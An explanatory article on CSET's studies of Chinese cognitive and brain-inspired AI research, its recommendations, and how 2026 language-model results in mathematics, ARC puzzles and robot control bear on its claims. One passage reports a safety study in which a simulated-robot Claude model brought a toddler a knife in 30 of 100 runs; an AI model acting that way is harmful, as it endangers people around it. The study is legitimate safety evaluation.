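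Most of CSET's other caveats concern work it may have missed. Governments keep strategic research secret. CSET also had no access to the full text of Chinese dissertations, whose titles suggested a higher proportion of relevant work than in the journals, and it lacked the resources to go through every paper's bibliography. So there is probably more relevant research than the corpus contains, but how much of it was aimed at general AI remains uncertain. CSET also warns that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest or most likely route to general AI.

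In its one-page summary, CSET went further and wrote that scholars were "working under a mandate" to gain a first-mover advantage. Funding records might have supported this claim. CSET checked for national grants when it scored papers, but the study does not report how many papers had one, and even a full count would not show how much money was involved. Hannas later collected Chinese funding plans for 2024 and 2025 that covered large generative models and several brain-inspired approaches, but he told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly how much China's research system spends.

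"China's Cognitive AI Research" examines whether the public claims about general AI were genuine, and the papers it collects are fairly good evidence that they were. If the claims had been empty, experts would have struggled to find hundreds of serious papers on reasoning, memory and learning from few examples, many of them from the institutes that made the claims. It is reasonable to conclude that Chinese scientists are doing research that could contribute to general AI, though the papers alone mostly don't show whether that is its purpose.

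### Recommendations and the "missile gap"

"China's Cognitive AI Research" mainly recommended a national programme to monitor foreign technology from public sources, with professional staff and support from government, universities and policy institutes. It also called for more automation, because the study's hand-built search was too laborious to sustain. The case for a national programme did not depend on the 2023 findings, since Hannas and colleagues had already called in 2020 for a central body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence agencies.

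CSET also welcomed contact with Chinese scientists, including on AI safety, and asked both countries to keep their research visible to each other. It cited the "missile gap" in support. If a country restricts access to its journals, rivals may assume the worst and take measures that provoke countermeasures. They may also turn to spying, which would make research even less visible.

According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, Americans came to believe in a Soviet lead by comparing their own planned missile force with reasonable but mistaken estimates of future Soviet strength. Better aerial and satellite photography later gave the agency a more accurate picture. American reconnaissance, not Soviet openness, corrected the error, so the episode supports CSET's call for monitoring better than its call for mutual visibility. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because counting a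 country's papers cannot show how close it is to general AI in the way that photographs can show how many missiles it has.

An analyst who collects only a rival's most advanced work, without comparing it with anything else, could help create a false belief that the rival is ahead, like the Cold War "missile gap". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI, and that a government which wrongly believes it is in a race may take catastrophic risks. It recommends tracking the electricity that Chinese data centres use and the effects of chip smuggling, and listing key institutions and researchers. Data on electricity and chips would reveal more about capability than papers do, at least for systems that need a lot of computing power.

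*China's Cognitive AI Research* ends its recommendations by urging caution about one-sided limits on general AI. It accepts that an unrestrained race is risky, but also sees risks in unilateral restrictions, unverifiable agreements and ethical rules that only one side follows. This argument is strongest if China is competing hard for general AI, but CSET tested a weaker claim. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing toward general AI at all, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other axes of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. CSET's later report on Chinese critiques of large language models again recommended monitoring, and added a call for the American government to support alternative routes to general AI.

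Press coverage made the findings sound more dramatic. CSET's *China Aims To Replicate Human Brain in Bid To Dominate Global AI* (2023), a notice on its website, takes its title from a Newsweek feature of 19 September 2023 that drew on the study. However, many papers in the corpus do not imitate the brain, and CSET had not tested whether China was likely to dominate. The feature's opening lines, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, linked brain-inspired research to control over more than a billion people and quoted Gao Wen on "bionic retina computing" for managing cities. CSET had set aside most of the papers it found on surveillance of that general kind.

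## What working systems show about the different routes

The 2023 study left open whether modelling human cognition is the quickest way to general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a January 2025 CSET paper by the same four authors, argues that a general AI must be able to reason and to tell fact from invention. It says language models have no mechanism for either, and that making them bigger will not supply one. Western companies have nevertheless bet almost entirely on language models, while China also backs other routes. If language models do not lead to general AI, China may gain an advantage.

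### The case against language models

A language model blends patterns from its training text, which lets it answer questions the text never contained. The same blending can produce false answers that sound right, which researchers call hallucinations. CSET considered this fault inherent because neural networks, unlike the brain, do not store facts separately from the guesses that fill the gaps between them.

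CSET cited research on scale in which larger models were more likely to give wrong answers, and other research that traced apparent leaps in ability to how the tests were scored. It also reported some evidence in favor of scale. Models had improved at reasoning about other people's beliefs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for example, and OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, had improved further. CSET thought o1 still lacked a core "reasoning engine".

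An endnote gives one of the few measurements behind this judgement. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles to be solved from a few examples, people averaged 80 percent and the best AI systems about 30 percent. The AI figure was already out of date when CSET published, because a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent a few weeks earlier, in December 2024.

CSET used solar panels to show how China might profit from investing early in alternatives to language models. Government decisions at the start of the century helped China reach at least 75 percent of world solar panel production. But solar panels already worked, and China made them better and cheaper. Nobody knows yet whether the alternatives to language models will lead to general AI, so investing in them early is much riskier.

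### What the Chinese critics want instead

CSET quotes about ten Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone can lead to general AI, though they disagree about what should follow. Zhu Songchun rejects the whole approach. He compares China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon, and says the models lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

Huang Tiejun of BAAI expects models to keep improving as they grow. He names three paths to general AI (large models, embodied models and brain emulation) and thinks reaching it will take a combination of them. His reason is that a model trained on stored data also needs to take in live information through several senses. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the language model company Zhipu, says that scaling "still has a long way to go". He wants models to be embodied in the world and thinks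 studying the brain may provide ideas, though a general AI need not work as the brain does.

Huang and Tang want to add to language models, so their views are weak evidence that these models are a dead end. An American company could make the same additions.

CSET then looked for research that matched these statements. It found 35 papers since 2021 through a keyword search for those that mentioned both general AI and language models, and 43 more through web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. The subject expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

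The 24 papers show that Chinese scientists know these problems well, but many of the papers are attempts to improve language models. These include work on more efficient fine-tuning, a survey of hallucination and a test of how well models understand long documents. Only three papers have spiking neural networks in their titles. As in 2023, CSET did not run the same search for another country.

CSET suggests that the built-in values Zhu favours would appeal to a government worried about what an opaque model might output. This would give the state a reason to fund his route even if language models turn out to be more capable.

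### Wuhan and the turn to embodied AI

CSET published two further reports in 2025 on what China was doing besides scaling up language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) described the city as a test bed. CASIA and Huawei were supplying its industry with AI services, partly through the Zidong Taichu model, which by then had a claimed 100 billion parameters. Zhu's joint institute in Wuhan was building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out a policy before adopting it. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said its uses included monitoring population flows.

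Hannas and colleagues expect the AI to develop toward general AI by learning from the city it helps to run. The Chinese descriptions they quote are mostly about planning and social control, and contain no results that show whether the simulator has made any AI more general.

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) argues that embodiment has become a national effort. In theory, an agent that acts in the world should hallucinate less, because it meets real constraints, and should never run out of new data. China's premier included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time in March 2025, and eight leading universities have announced plans for a degree in it.

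The report also counts papers from January 2022 to September 2025 that have at least one Chinese affiliation and use terms such as "embodied AI" in the title or abstract. Tsinghua University had 43, Peking University had 26, Zhejiang University had 17, and Beihang University, which has military ties, had 16. Nine of the twelve most prolific institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai. Output rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025.

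These are small numbers for a national effort, and a search for a phrase partly measures how fashionable the phrase is. A robotics group could enter the count by renaming work it was already doing. Hannas and colleagues also link a temporary rise in early 2023 to the new research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, although their timeline dates the Beijing centre to November of that year. They caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to general AI and that much of the work may simply produce better robots.

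The two reports support CSET's claim that China backs more than one route, but they don't show how the money is divided. Language models certainly get a large part of it. A single innovation centre in Shanghai hosted about 255 language model companies in April 2025.

### Language models in 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that two independent tools confirmed that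 the theorem in the files is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several proof checkers by different programmers accepted the proof.

The proof refutes Zhu's claim that language models lack mathematical reasoning. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so a model can guess freely and keep only what passes. CSET was right that the model has no such filter against hallucination inside it, but wrong to treat that as a barrier, since developers can add one outside it. The method works only where a reliable check exists, and no program can check a medical diagnosis or an election forecast the way Lean checks a proof.

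Zhu also calls language models impossible to interpret, and the proof gives that claim some support. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, so the computer had checked the proof well before people had a full explanation they could follow.

The successors of the ARC puzzles in CSET's endnote test reasoning more directly. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the goal and the controls. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapted setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning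 between requests and condenses long conversations. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, 100 percent with the adapted one.

The gap between the setups comes from memory, because a model that has to rebuild its understanding of a game from brief notes loses part of it. This weakness is close to CSET's complaint that language models cannot easily add new knowledge, but engineers reduced it by changing the software around the model. The high scores are also unlikely to come from recalling training data, because the games are meant to be new to the solver. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It wrote each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan.

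Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he suspected that the model would do best where answers can be verified. The Riemann proof fits that suspicion, as do the ARC games, where the score shows whether a plan worked.

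### Reinforcement learning and tools

A defender of CSET's argument can reply that these systems do more than predict text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Claude could also use Lean to check its steps. On this view, CSET was right that next-word prediction would not be enough, and developers succeeded because they added what was missing.

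This reply successfully defends the claim about scale. None of the 2026 results shows that a larger model trained only to predict text would have done as well. In the standard ARC setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum, with no change in the model's size.

The conclusion about China still does not hold. CSET counted o1 as a language model and judged that stepwise reasoning had left the basic problem unsolved, so it can't now say that o1's successors are not language models. CSET also described reinforcement learning as modelled on how the brain learns from rewards, and praised its combination with deep learning as a breakthrough of brain-inspired AI. By that standard, American companies have been using a brain-inspired method all along. CSET saw a danger that these companies would be stuck if text prediction fell short, but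 they did not get stuck.

### Language models in a robot's body

The remaining criticism is that language models know the world only through descriptions. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, told an interviewer in 2024 that they cannot "truly understand the physical world". Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting.

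GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Critics such as Zhang would have predicted these failures at handling objects, a skill people learn through their bodies, but not the successes.

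Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from a company that evaluates robot software, ranks general language models first and second overall, ahead of every system designed only to control robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gives the critics better evidence. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood what was around them, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experimenters designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But a model that could handle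 a situation in words could fail to recognise the same situation through a camera, which is what Chinese critics mean when they say that a model's words are not grounded in experience.

### What brain-inspired systems have achieved

The main practical promise of spiking neural networks is to save computation. In an ordinary network, every unit passes a number to the next layer at every step, and the computer multiplies each number by the strength of its connection. A spiking unit instead adds up the pulses it receives, sends a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold, and then starts again. Since a pulse is either there or not, the receiving unit can add the strength of that connection without multiplying. If 300 of a unit's 1,000 inputs fire, it performs 300 additions instead of 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions.

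A spiking network may need several rounds of pulses to convey what an ordinary network conveys in a single number, which reduces the saving. Standard AI chips reduce it further because they tend to process the silent units anyway, so the full benefit requires neuromorphic chips such as Tianjic.

CASIA's SpikingBrain is the most ambitious Chinese attempt to apply this to language. Its developers trained two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, on Chinese-made chips and described them in a September 2025 technical report. About 69 percent of the values in their spiking scheme were zero. The smaller model began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) more than 100 times faster than a conventional model did. Most of that gain comes from a method of relating distant parts of a text that needs less computation, and models without spikes can use the same method.

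The developers built the smaller model by converting Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Alibaba had released a year earlier, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. It nearly matched the original on standard tests, but Alibaba had by then released Qwen3. SpikingBrain is good evidence that ideas from neuroscience can make a language model more efficient to run, but not that they make one more intelligent.

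The papers on spiking neural networks among CSET's 24 address narrower problems. Zeng Yi's group at CASIA used a spiking network to help several agents cooperate by modelling one another's minds, and a team under Xu Bo reduced catastrophic forgetting.

BIGAI's simulated child, Tongtong, is harder to compare with other systems. When the institute presented her in January 2024, it likened her abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Zhu's Tong Test, which BIGAI scientists designed, covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, along with five levels of values. Comparing Tongtong to a child does not show whether she can do anything a language model cannot. Testing both on the same unfamiliar tasks, such as the ARC games, would help show that.

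### Where the routes merge

Much of China's work on alternatives already includes a language model. SpikingBrain is one example. BIGAI scientists used the open language model Vicuna to build another system on CSET's list, an agent that perceives and acts in three-dimensional scenes. A Tsinghua University social simulator, which Hannas and colleagues treat as a continuation of the Wuhan project, fills its virtual society with agents that run on language models. BAAI's RoboBrain, released in 2025, is a model for images and language that plans a robot's actions.

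In November 2023 China's industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, whom Hannas and colleagues quote in support of embodiment, says a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot".

钛媒体's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, a Chinese trade-press article of October 2026, explains that until recently a language model usually turned a request such as "draw a bridge" into instructions, and a separate model, trained on data from robots, moved the arm. GPT-6 Astra can do both jobs. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Without a model specially trained for the arm, Astra painted the bridge, looked at the result and tried again, and its fifth version was strikingly good.

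Supporters of embodied AI recommend this kind of learning by trial and feedback, and here a language model did it. The merging of the routes also makes it harder for China to gain an advantage from alternatives alone. The humanoid in the Artificial Analysis test is a Unitree G1, designed by a company in Hangzhou, but the models that controlled it best were American. China's strength in robots could still matter a great deal, since robots produce data that no text contains. But if language models are the best way to control robots, Chinese developers will need language models as good as anyone's to make full use of that strength.
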